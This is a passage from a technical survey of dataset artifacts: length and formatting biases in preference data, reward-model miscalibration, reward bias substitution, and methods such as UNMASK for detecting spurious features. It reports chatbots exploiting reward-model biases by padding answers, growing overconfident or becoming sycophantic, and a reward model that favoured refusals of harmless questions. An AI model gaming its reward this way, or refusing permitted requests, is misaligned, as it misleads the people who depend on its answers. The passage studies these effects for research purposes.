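Before training, VSI-Bench and MMStar looked about equally safe. Training revealed many more clues in VSI-Bench, which the untrained model had not been using. By contrast, without seeing the images, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, which tests university-level knowledge. But training on the test set didn't help Qwen2-7B, so GPT-4o's success probably comes from knowledge.

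Filtering out questions that untrained models can guess may leave in clues that a trained model can learn. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, and its creators selected it partly to make the answers harder to guess from the options. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier that scored 93% on GoldenSwag from the answer options alone, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

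Early models also seem to have made little use of the length cue in HaluEval. When Li and colleagues asked models to judge one answer at a time, two models from 2023, ChatGPT and Claude 2, were right 62.6% and 69.8% of the time. The six-feature classifier reached 94.4% without using the questions. A newer model could score 95% either by checking the facts or by relying on answer length, and one could not tell which from the score alone.

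## Artifacts in preference datasets

Response length, the main clue in HaluEval, is also a clue in much of the data that developers use to train chatbots. This data often consists of preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers train a reward model to give the chosen response a higher score, then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. If chosen responses tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot may learn to pad its answers.

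### Chosen minus rejected

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952. It turns the scores r_A and r_B of two responses into the probability that A is the chosen one:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Adding the same amount to both scores leaves this probability unchanged, so a property that the two responses share cannot help to predict the choice. The natural statistic for a feature f is therefore its difference within the pair:

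Δf = f(chosen response) − f(rejected response)

Taking the difference also removes variation between prompts. A request for an essay gets two long responses and a trivia question gets two short ones, and this variation could hide a small but consistent length gap between chosen and rejected responses.

Suppose the chosen response is longer in 600 of 1,000 pairs. A rule that always picks the longer response is right 60% of the time. If length were unrelated to the choice, the expected count would be 500 with a standard deviation of 15.8, so z is about 6.3. As with common words, even a slight skew gets a high z-score in a large dataset. If the chosen response is longer in 51% of 75,000 pairs, z is about 5.5.

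For a yes-or-no feature, such as containing a list, only pairs in which exactly one response has the feature are informative. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 200 of which are informative, and the response with the list wins 130 of those 200, or 65%. A rule that picks the response with the list would have an overall accuracy of only 53%, because its accuracy on the other 800 pairs would be at chance.

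To study several features together, one can fit a logistic regression to the differences in those features between the two responses. The weight for lists then reflects how much a list helps when the responses are equally long.

Ignoring the pairing can also lead to wrong conclusions about a reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published method for removing the correlation between reward and length. Across all responses, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

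### Length

A modest skew in the data can have a large effect on a chatbot. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to general questions. In Stack, the chosen answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical site. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one of them from a prompt meant to produce worse output. All three slightly favoured longer responses, which were preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, according to the summary in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

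Reward models trained on the WebGPT, RLCD and Stack datasets had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between a response's length and its score. When the researchers trained a chatbot with the WebGPT reward model, its average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack.

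Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting chatbot beat the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the one trained with the reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may be biased towards longer responses. However, choosing the longest of eight responses from the original chatbot won only 48% of the time, so this bias is probably not the whole explanation. They suggest that a penalty for diverging too far from the original chatbot led to more descriptive answers instead of repetitive ones.

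The direction of the length skew can depend on how the dataset was built. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen et al., 2025) compared three datasets of responses to questions about images. The chosen response was longer in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V and 59.8% in VLFeedback, but only 31.5% in POVID. POVID's rejected responses were made by inserting false details into standard answers, which probably made them longer, so its length skew is very likely an artifact.

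The researchers also trained reward models without the images, much like the hypothesis-only test. On new pairs from the same dataset, accuracy was between 85.4% and 99.5%, less than two points lower than for models trained with the images. Accuracy fell only slightly on test pairs balanced for length, so the text must contain clues other than length.

### Skew in the data and skew in reward models

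*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) compares the skew of five features in a training set with the preferences of reward models trained on it. The features are length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

The training set was Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 pairs from several sources. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a weak skew. If 500 of the pairs differed in jargon, for example, z would be about 2.0, too low to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for five features.

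To measure the models' preferences, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, which should differ mainly in that feature. For each of 100 such pairs per feature, they also took the majority verdict of three people. They computed two rates:

- The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature.
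- The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model and the majority of people disagree.

On average, four reward models trained on Skywork preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models preferred the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, and people preferred it 20.9% of the time. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

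The skew in the data was a poor guide to where the models and people would disagree. Structure was more skewed than jargon, but its miscalibration rate was only about 15%, compared with above 50% for jargon. The experiment also can't show that the training pairs caused the models' preferences, because all four models trained on the same collection and could have acquired a preference for jargon earlier, from general text.

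Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and the preferred version averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Because these averages have opposite signs, the models and people disagree more than Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest when they describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's.

As a remedy, they added training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated version of a feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was clear for jargon and vagueness, but the change for length was within the margin of error. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, perhaps because the models had not favoured these features more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

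### Separating formatting from length

Wang and colleagues examined 74,508 Skywork pairs, but their correlations do not measure which responses people preferred. The researchers first trained a reward model on the pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with incorrect ones in different styles. The model chose the correct response 87.6% of the time when that response was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 42.4% of the time when it was plainer.

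They then estimated how each training pair affected these results and computed a weight for each that should reduce the gap. The correlations are between these weights and the chosen-minus-rejected differences. A negative correlation means that the method gave less weight to pairs whose chosen response had more of the feature. The strongest was −0.228, for the number of words. The correlations for formatting were weaker, and they almost disappeared among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words:

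| Feature | All pairs | Pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered lists | −0.075 | −0.006 |
| Bullet points | −0.073 | +0.005 |
| Headers | −0.063 | −0.018 |
| Words in capitals | −0.055 | +0.016 |

Longer responses tend to have more formatting, so the weights for formatting mostly reflected length. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't control for length when they reported 65.5% for structure, so some of that figure may also reflect length.

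It may also partly reflect which model wrote each response. Wang and colleagues note that in one of Skywork's sources, which supplies 30% of the pairs, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model wrote the rejected ones. If the instruction-tuned model used more lists, structure would help identify a response's author, as length does in HaluEval.

Length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights (a correlation of −0.228). When the researchers set the weights by length alone, at a similar overall strength, the new reward model had the opposite preference. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on the pairs with a plainer correct response but fell to 46.3% on the pairs with a longer or more formatted one.

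### Rankings of nuisance variables

Preference labels don't have to come from comparisons of chatbot responses. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected existing judgements of 2.8 million texts, including votes, prizes and editors' decisions. For each of twelve prediction tasks they listed between 22 and 70 nuisance variables, which predict the label but in their view don't measure quality. They ranked these by the AUC that each achieves alone. These are some of the variables at the top:

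| Judgement | Strongest nuisance variables |
|---|---|
| Paper accepted or rejected | unidiomatic English, link to a public repository in the abstract, passive voice |
| Upvotes for a story | short broken paragraphs, blank lines, dialogue punctuation |
| Upvotes for a joke | several measures of overlap with well-known jokes |
| Accepted answer to a maths question | number of answers, position of the answer, whether it is the first |

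The paper names the top three features for each task but doesn't give their individual AUCs, so the table doesn't show how strong each one is. The number of answers probably predicts acceptance because an answer with fewer rivals has a better chance. This effect would disappear in a comparison of two answers to the same question, but the effect of position would remain.

Removing the influence of all the listed variables from a trained model's scores lowered its AUC from 0.777 to 0.654 for paper acceptance and from 0.792 to 0.737 for stories. Spangher and colleagues point out that this adjustment may also remove real differences in quality that correlate with the variables. The list is also open to dispute, since clear English is arguably part of what makes a paper good.

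Other clues are plainly artifacts, such as the style of quotation marks in entries to a caption contest in *The New Yorker*. The finalists came from the magazine's own system and had typographic quotation marks, while the other entries came from a research site and had straight quotation marks or none. A classifier could tell finalists from the rest with an AUC of 0.996, which dropped to 0.730 after a first round of cleaning.

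### An audit before release

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses to each of 2,830 questions. The prompt for the chosen response included the user's requirements, and the prompt for the rejected one included an instruction to avoid meeting them.

To check whether style gave away the label, they trained two logistic regressions. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry little of the content. The other used five numbers: the length of the response, the number of sentences, their average length, the variety of words and the density of punctuation. They trained on 80% of the users and tested on the rest:

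| Features | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five style measures | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark has no exploitable stylistic shortcut, but from these figures it appears to have a moderate one. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% on the arts questions, barely more than the function-word classifier. If the classifiers judged responses one at a time, they would probably be more accurate when comparing two. Under the simplest assumptions (independent, normally distributed scores), 65% accuracy on single responses corresponds to about 71% on pairs.

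Two further checks are more reassuring. The chosen responses shared more words with the user's requirements than the rejected ones did, as they should. When another language model paraphrased every response, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the models were not relying on exact wording. However, paraphrasing may not have changed length or sentence count much.

Human raters also scored the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so a reward model could beat chance by picking the generally better response, without using any information about the user. Running these checks before release at least lets people who use the dataset compare a reward model's score with what style alone can achieve.

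### When people have good reasons for the preference

A longer response may be better because it contains more information, and a list can make instructions easier to follow, so a correlation between length and choice is not in itself an artifact. In the ordinary preference data described above, people usually prefer the longer response. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen a response and change nothing else, people preferred the longer version only a third of the time. The questions and judges were different, but the contrast suggests that people often prefer longer responses for their content.

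Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the skew by balancing the training pairs, so that the chosen response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. The reward models became less accurate on held-out pairs:

| Dataset | Accuracy before balancing | After | Length correlation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
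| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

If the held-out pairs still favoured longer responses, any model that stopped using length would lose accuracy, whether or not the skew was an artifact, so this drop does not prove that length was a legitimate signal. The WebGPT model may have learned little apart from length, since its accuracy after balancing was close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so other features correlated with length probably took its place, as word pairs did when researchers balanced single words.

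Wang and colleagues found a case in which length was a by-product of a difference that should affect the preference, namely whether the response answered the question or refused. Their reweighted model did much worse on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on pairs where the correct response was longer or more formatted than an incorrect refusal. They traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs less weight, which weakened the evidence that answering was better than refusing. Restoring their normal weight raised accuracy to 83.0%.

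Spangher and colleagues end their audit by explicitly deciding whether each feature should count. A language model classifies each feature as measuring either the quality of the work or the circumstances of its collection, and a second model resolves disagreements. The researchers describe the verdict on length as a choice about what the dataset should measure, and one that others can challenge.

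### Correcting one feature can worsen another

Khani and Liang showed that, in linear models, removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. Preference training has an equivalent effect, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

They trained a small Llama 3.2 chatbot with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

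They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ:

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for predicting correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the penalty would have looked successful to someone who checked only that and length. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes in both.

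The mechanism is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the chatbot became more confident because confidence was another way to earn reward. A simpler possibility is that its responses became shorter by losing caveats and some useful reasoning. The penalty may also have been too strong, since the reward model may have had little length bias to correct. That model came from a newer Skywork series trained on far more data, and it scored 86.5% on the RM-Bench pairs in which the correct response was the plainer one.

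Length can also be linked to sycophancy. Among 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the chatbot and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic responses, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

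Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it is computed using the true quality of each response. A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model will write different responses from those in the set, and features can be correlated differently in them. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot, or to select among its responses, and then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the results. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough of this evidence to rule out a substitution.

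## Whether models use the features that detectors flag

There are two ways to check a detector's list of flagged features against a trained model. One is to remove each feature from some inputs, without changing the correct answers, and count how many removals change the model's predictions. The other is to look for features that the model uses but the list omits. If a detector flags ten features, and the model uses eight of them plus four others, the detector's precision is 80% and its recall is 67%.

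Researchers have measured something like precision in a few cases. Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Single-word inputs

Gardner and colleagues tested whether the words with high z-scores in their scan influence trained models. They used ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. They gave the model each word that occurred at least 20 times, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability of the suspect label over the two inputs.

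They assigned each word to the label for which its z-score was highest, and compared the 50 highest-scoring words under each label with the 50 lowest. In SNLI, the predicted probability of the label was higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The gap for entailment in RTE was only 2.2 points, probably because RTE has about a hundredth as much training data as SNLI.

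These inputs are very unnatural, and an empty hypothesis has no correct label. Gardner and colleagues chose them because swapping words within real sentences would often produce nonsense, but they warn that a model may treat a word differently in context. The first group also probably contains more common words than the second, so the comparison mixes the effects of skew and frequency. The gap is an average over 50 words, so a few words like "nobody" could account for much of it.

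### From a proposed rule to an edited example

The most complete test so far is UNMASK, the method by Ravuru and Srivastava in which a language model proposes features as lines of code. On MNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 unlabelled training examples in batches of 40 and proposes up to five patterns per batch.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the system merges near-duplicates. This reduced 625 proposals to 172 rules.
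3. Fisher's exact test checks each rule against each label on 70% of the examples, with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 0.05 and a minimum odds ratio of 1.5.
4. The rules that pass take the test again on the other 30%. The system keeps the ten survivors with the best combined score for odds ratio, frequency and precision.
5. A screening test checks whether the trained classifier predicts the suspect label too often when the feature is present and the correct label is different.
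6. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the feature. The code confirms that it is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without seeing the old label. The system rejects the edit if the labels differ.
7. A feature counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the suspect label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01 in a paired t-test.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, given how many examples have the feature and how many have the label. Unlike the z-test, it works for small counts. Suppose three labels are equally common, and a feature occurs in five examples that all have the same label. The p-value is about (1/3)⁵, or 0.0041. The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off was 0.0040, so this feature would just fail, but one with six such examples would pass.

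### Nine of ten on BERT, six of ten on RoBERTa

Ravuru and Srivastava trained three BERT and three RoBERTa classifiers, and the verdicts were the same for all three of each kind. The drops below are for BERT, in percentage points:

| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Drop | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 | used | used |
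| Over half of the shorter sentence shared | entailment | 3.2 | 188 | 13.2 | used | used |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.1 | 141 | 11.4 | used | used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 | used | used |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | 8.6 | used | used |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 | used | used |
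| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | 10.1 | used | no |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 | used | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | 6.7 | used | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 | no | no |

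Nine out of ten is high precision, but the features overlap heavily. Three measure shared words and six involve negation or absolute words, so the test covers roughly three writing habits, all of which earlier researchers had found. The ten were also the best of 172 rules, and lower-ranked ones might do worse.

The odds ratio predicted the size of the effect poorly. Across the ten features, its rank correlation with the drop in probability was about −0.3, compared with about 0.7 for the share of the label's examples that have the feature. Ten overlapping features are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that a detector should report how common a feature is.

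Ravuru and Srivastava use the last feature in the table to argue that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the feature. The point is sound, but this example is weak evidence for it. The reported percentages imply that the feature occurred in only six of the held-out examples, five of them contradictions. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is roughly 1.2 to 86.

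The test of reliance was just as uncertain, and the feature may well influence BERT. The average drop for this feature was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the features that passed, but it came from only 27 edited examples. The researchers estimated the test's power at 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size about a third of the time. At their stricter significance level of 0.01, the chance falls to about 15%, and they would have needed roughly 120 examples to raise it to 80%.

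The three features that only BERT used are better evidence that a model may not use a feature that correlates with the label in its training data. RoBERTa was trained on the same dataset and tested on the same edited examples, yet its average drop was below 3 points for each of these features. The screening test did not reveal this difference because all ten features passed it for both models.

### What an edit changes

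When an example contains several of the ten features, GPT-4o tries to remove them all in one edit. For example, a single edit to a pair about temples in Nepal removed four features, all linked to contradiction. The researchers acknowledge that the drop in such cases reflects the whole edit and is an upper limit on what each feature contributes.

On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter test that removed one feature and kept the others. All ten features had passed when removed together, with drops of 24 to 67 points, but interjections failed the stricter test on BERT. The verdicts for MNLI are based on joint removal.

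An edit can also remove too little. In the Nepal example, the original hypothesis used "neither" and "no one", and the new version uses "cannot" and "unknown". The code counts the negation as gone because "cannot" is not on its list, but the sentence is still negative. If BERT responds to negation in general, the measured drop will understate how much it relies on negation.

Changes in meaning are a more serious problem. The correct label for each edited MNLI example was originally the suspect label, so an edit that accidentally made "neutral" correct would lower the suspect label's probability even in a perfect model. A person who checked 50 edited MNLI pairs judged that five had changed in this way, for example because the edit softened "never" to "rarely". If a model's answer changed in a tenth of cases for this reason, that alone could produce an average drop of up to 10 points, as large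 as most of the effects for contradiction.

This probably doesn't explain all of the results. The five cases were borderline and would have passed under a looser standard. RoBERTa's output also barely changed after the edits for three of the contradiction features, which suggests that those edits mostly preserved the meaning. Testing equally large edits that leave the feature in place would help settle the question.

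The 3-point threshold is another judgement call. It applies to an average, so a feature that strongly affects a few examples could fall below it. A feature can also exceed the threshold without changing any answers, since a drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves the predicted label the same.

### Why no sentiment word passed

On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb, the system flagged words such as "terrible", "stupid" and "excellent". Their average odds ratios were about 5, higher than for most MNLI features. Five of the ten features for SST-2 and eight of the ten for IMDb occurred often enough to test. None passed, and the average drops were 0.3 points for SST-2 and 0.7 for IMDb. This experiment used one BERT classifier per dataset.

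Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because sentiment words express what the task measures. They also describe the words as correlations that the models have learned to ignore, but the result doesn't show this. An edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to leave or add other negative wording, so even a classifier that only adds up positive and negative words should make the same prediction. IMDb reviews also average 231 tokens, so one word rarely affects the prediction much.

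Another result from the same experiment suggests that the IMDb classifier uses this information. When the researchers erased the directions associated with the eight features from its internal representations, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. This erasure is much cruder than an edit and probably removed a lot of other sentiment information. Still, if removing a word has no effect, that shows only that the model doesn't need that word when the rest of the text supports the same label.

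### PMI words and proposed rules on CivilComments

The ten words with the highest PMI in CivilComments are all insults, and none refers to any of the eight identities annotated in the dataset. UNMASK's rules cover six of the eight, missing only male and female. UNMASK had no access to the identity labels, so this is good recall, at least on one known set of artifacts.

To compare the lists further, Ravuru and Srivastava used each one to divide the training data into groups, then retrained BERT's last layer on a balanced sample of the groups:

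| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% |
| Language model's proposals, unfiltered | 65.1% |
| PMI words that passed the statistical filter | 68.2% |
| UNMASK, all ten rules | 70.7% |
| UNMASK, nine rules that passed the stricter test | 71.8% |

The paper reports an advantage of 3.7 points over filtered PMI words, but this compares rules already tested on the model with words that weren't. With all ten rules the advantage is 2.5 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (2.8). The filter seems to help, since it raised the result for PMI words by 3.4 points.

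The order reversed with a product of experts, which gave 69.3% with the PMI words and 66.0% with the rules. The rules made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about every identity and less accurate on toxic ones. Neither comparison shows which list contains more features that BERT uses. The rule with the largest effect in the editing test was a list of insults, so BERT may well use the PMI words too.

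The method is cheap, at about $9.50 in language-model fees for a full run on MNLI. It is also fairly stable, since eight of the top ten features matched the original ones when the researchers repeated the search with an open model, gpt-oss-120b.

### A scan of preference data without a model

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a six-part benchmark for reward models. In the Focus part, responses of more than 300 words tended to be the rejected ones, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In the mathematics part, responses containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" tended to be the chosen ones, with an odds ratio of 22.7. In Precise_IF, none of the 95 candidate rules was significant.

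The strongest association (odds ratio 161) was between refusing a request for personal information and being the chosen response. Refusing is often the right answer to such a request, so this is hardly an artifact. A rule about the names of the Hogwarts houses also passed the filter (odds ratio 3.6), probably because a few questions about *Harry Potter* had several responses each and the test treats those responses as independent.

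The scan involved no reward model, so it can't show whether any model relies on these features. In the comparison described earlier, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that training data and reward models can differ considerably.

### Models that could ignore the premise

Hypothesis-only classifiers succeed on SNLI, which shows that a model could ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on both sentences does ignore it. Their RoBERTa classifier was 91% accurate when given both sentences, and a separate one trained on the hypothesis alone was 70% accurate.

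They chose test examples that either the hypothesis-only classifier or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. They then rewrote the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct label changed. In one example, the original premise is that a girl is walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding it in a desert. In the new premise, she is riding the ox in the Sahara, so the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment.

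If the full classifier relied only on the hypothesis, it would keep its old answer and be wrong nearly every time. These are its accuracies on the edited examples, with 50 in each group:

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average was 73%, so the classifier uses the premise. Accuracy was similar, at 75% to 76%, on 300 examples from a related task in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only result is a warning sign that the full model may ignore context, but doesn't prove that it does.

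But a model can use the premise and still rely partly on an artifact. The classifier was 18 points less accurate on the edited examples than on the ordinary test, and it did worst when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain extra details, which may have still pulled the prediction towards "neutral". The edited examples could also be harder, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much the classifier relies on the artifact.

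A larger test found that the answer depends on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one part of each input with the corresponding part of a random example. In MNLI, the two sentences should then be unrelated and the label neutral. They counted how often a model changed its prediction when it had first predicted entailment or contradiction.

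Fine-tuned models changed their predictions in only 47% to 82% of the MNLI examples. On SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about short passages, every model did so in at least 97.6% of examples. Yet the correlation between part of the input and the answer was stronger in the reading datasets than in MNLI. Models nearly always used both parts of the input when this correlation was weak, but a strong correlation did not predict whether they would.

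The swap test can also give misleading results. A model that relies on word overlap can do well, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. If a model uses both sentences, it may label two unrelated statements a contradiction and so appear to ignore the premise. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked. Many SNLI captions describe people, and two captions about "a man" can easily contradict each other.

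A similar issue arises with large language models that can answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Balepur and colleagues found that three models answering without written reasoning scored about as well without the question as with it. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores. Across all models and datasets, it significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 cases when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options, so the models must have used the questions for at least some of the gain.

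### Starting from the model's predictions

Unlike a word count, an attribution method starts from a model's prediction and estimates which parts of the input, or which training examples, were responsible for it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined both kinds of attribution in a method that finds the training examples with the most influence on a prediction, then highlights the words that made those examples influential.

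They tested it on IMDb reviews that contain a numerical score such as "8/10". They first confirmed that a BERT classifier relied on these scores. Deleting the score changed 9% of predictions, while replacing each score r with 10 − r changed 34%. Deleting a feature can therefore reveal much less of its influence than reversing it, which is another reason to be careful when a deletion shows no effect.

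The researchers then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five words that each method ranked highest for a review. Standard attribution to words in the review ranked a number in the top five for 64% to 78% of reviews, and the combined methods did so for 48% to 99%. The top five words by PMI included one number. The top five by z-score included none, although the z-test ranked scores in its top ten. As Pezeshkpour and colleagues note, the comparison is unfair to the statistical methods, because every test review contained a score and only the attribution methods could use those reviews.

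They also searched for unknown artifacts in tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The highlighted words included "white", "you" and the exclamation mark. Hiding "white" changed the prediction for 33% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 14% for "you", 8% for the exclamation mark and 2% for a random word. PMI and z-scores also ranked "is", "the" and "trash" highly, and hiding these changed 5% to 13% of predictions. These two statistics had therefore picked out features that the model used, though hiding a word like "trash" can also change the correct label.

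In a small study, nine graduate students tried to identify words that the researchers had planted in the training data. They found 47% with the combined method, 32% with highlighted words from the test review and 4% with influential training examples alone. All of these methods need test examples that contain the artifact, preferably ones where it misleads the model. Finding such examples is the hardest part when the artifact is unknown.

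### Recognising a dataset from a trained model

If models absorb the correlations in their training data, it might be possible to identify the data from the model. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026), in *idSCD*, tried this with Pythia-14M, a very small language model fine-tuned to classify text. For each keyword u and label y, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's representation of the keyword and the weights for the label, then subtracted the lowest similarity across the labels:

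C(u, y) = sim(u, y) − min over y′ of sim(u, y′)

If a keyword has similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to three labels, its scores are 0.25, 0.05 and 0. The full list of scores is the model's fingerprint. To test whether a model was trained on a given dataset, the researchers train a reference model on that dataset alone and compute the correlation between the two models' fingerprints.

They tried this on datasets for classifying emotions, sentences in medical abstracts and the native language of people writing in English. For emotions, the method distinguished models trained on a dataset from those that weren't with an AUC of 0.980, about 8% better than the best alternative. It was also the best method on the medical data, which the researchers had split by topic in a way that suits the method. On native languages, it was about 3% worse than the best alternative.

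This is evidence that a dataset's word-label correlations leave a recognisable pattern in a model, but it doesn't show that the model relies on any particular artifact. The keywords include words that legitimately express an emotion, and the researchers didn't edit inputs to see whether the predictions changed. Some of the match may not come from learning, because the researchers extracted keywords separately for each model's training data and gave a score of zero to any keyword missing from that list. The zeros alone therefore provide information about which texts the model saw. Gobeajă and colleagues also note that a near-duplicate of the real training set could score just as highly.

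### Features in use that the lists omit

Some features affect a model without being correlated with any label, so no word-label statistic could flag them. Some of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions have the form "Is X the same as Y?", which is not associated with either answer across the dataset. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed these to "Is X different from Y?", every correct answer reversed, but only 23% of BERT's predictions did. The model was using the form of the question in a way that didn't reflect its meaning.

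UNMASK can find features more complex than a word count, but only those that fit in a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava say it cannot detect topic, style or other patterns of meaning. When they used its MNLI features to train BERT with a weighted product of experts, accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. However, the model was still right on only 19% of the examples where the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise but didn't follow from it. Either the ten features don't fully describe the shortcut or the training didn't remove enough of BERT's reliance on them.

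Style was the main problem in a widely used collection of real and fake news. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) notes that all the real articles came from Reuters, whose name appears in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the fake ones. Almost any detector would flag the name, but after Verma removed it, along with duplicate articles and a topic field that gave away the label, a linear classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.994 to 0.981.

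The original classifier may still have used the name despite that small drop, because Verma trained a new classifier on the cleaned articles, and it could rely on other clues instead. Testing whether a model uses a feature requires editing its inputs while keeping the model fixed. Retraining tests whether other clues in the data are enough. Here there were many, since deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left an F1 score of 0.926. Verma attributes this to differences in editorial style spread across the whole vocabulary. Classifiers trained on the news articles did barely better than guessing on LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57. The change from long articles to short claims probably accounts for some of that failure.

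## Why models use some correlated features and not others

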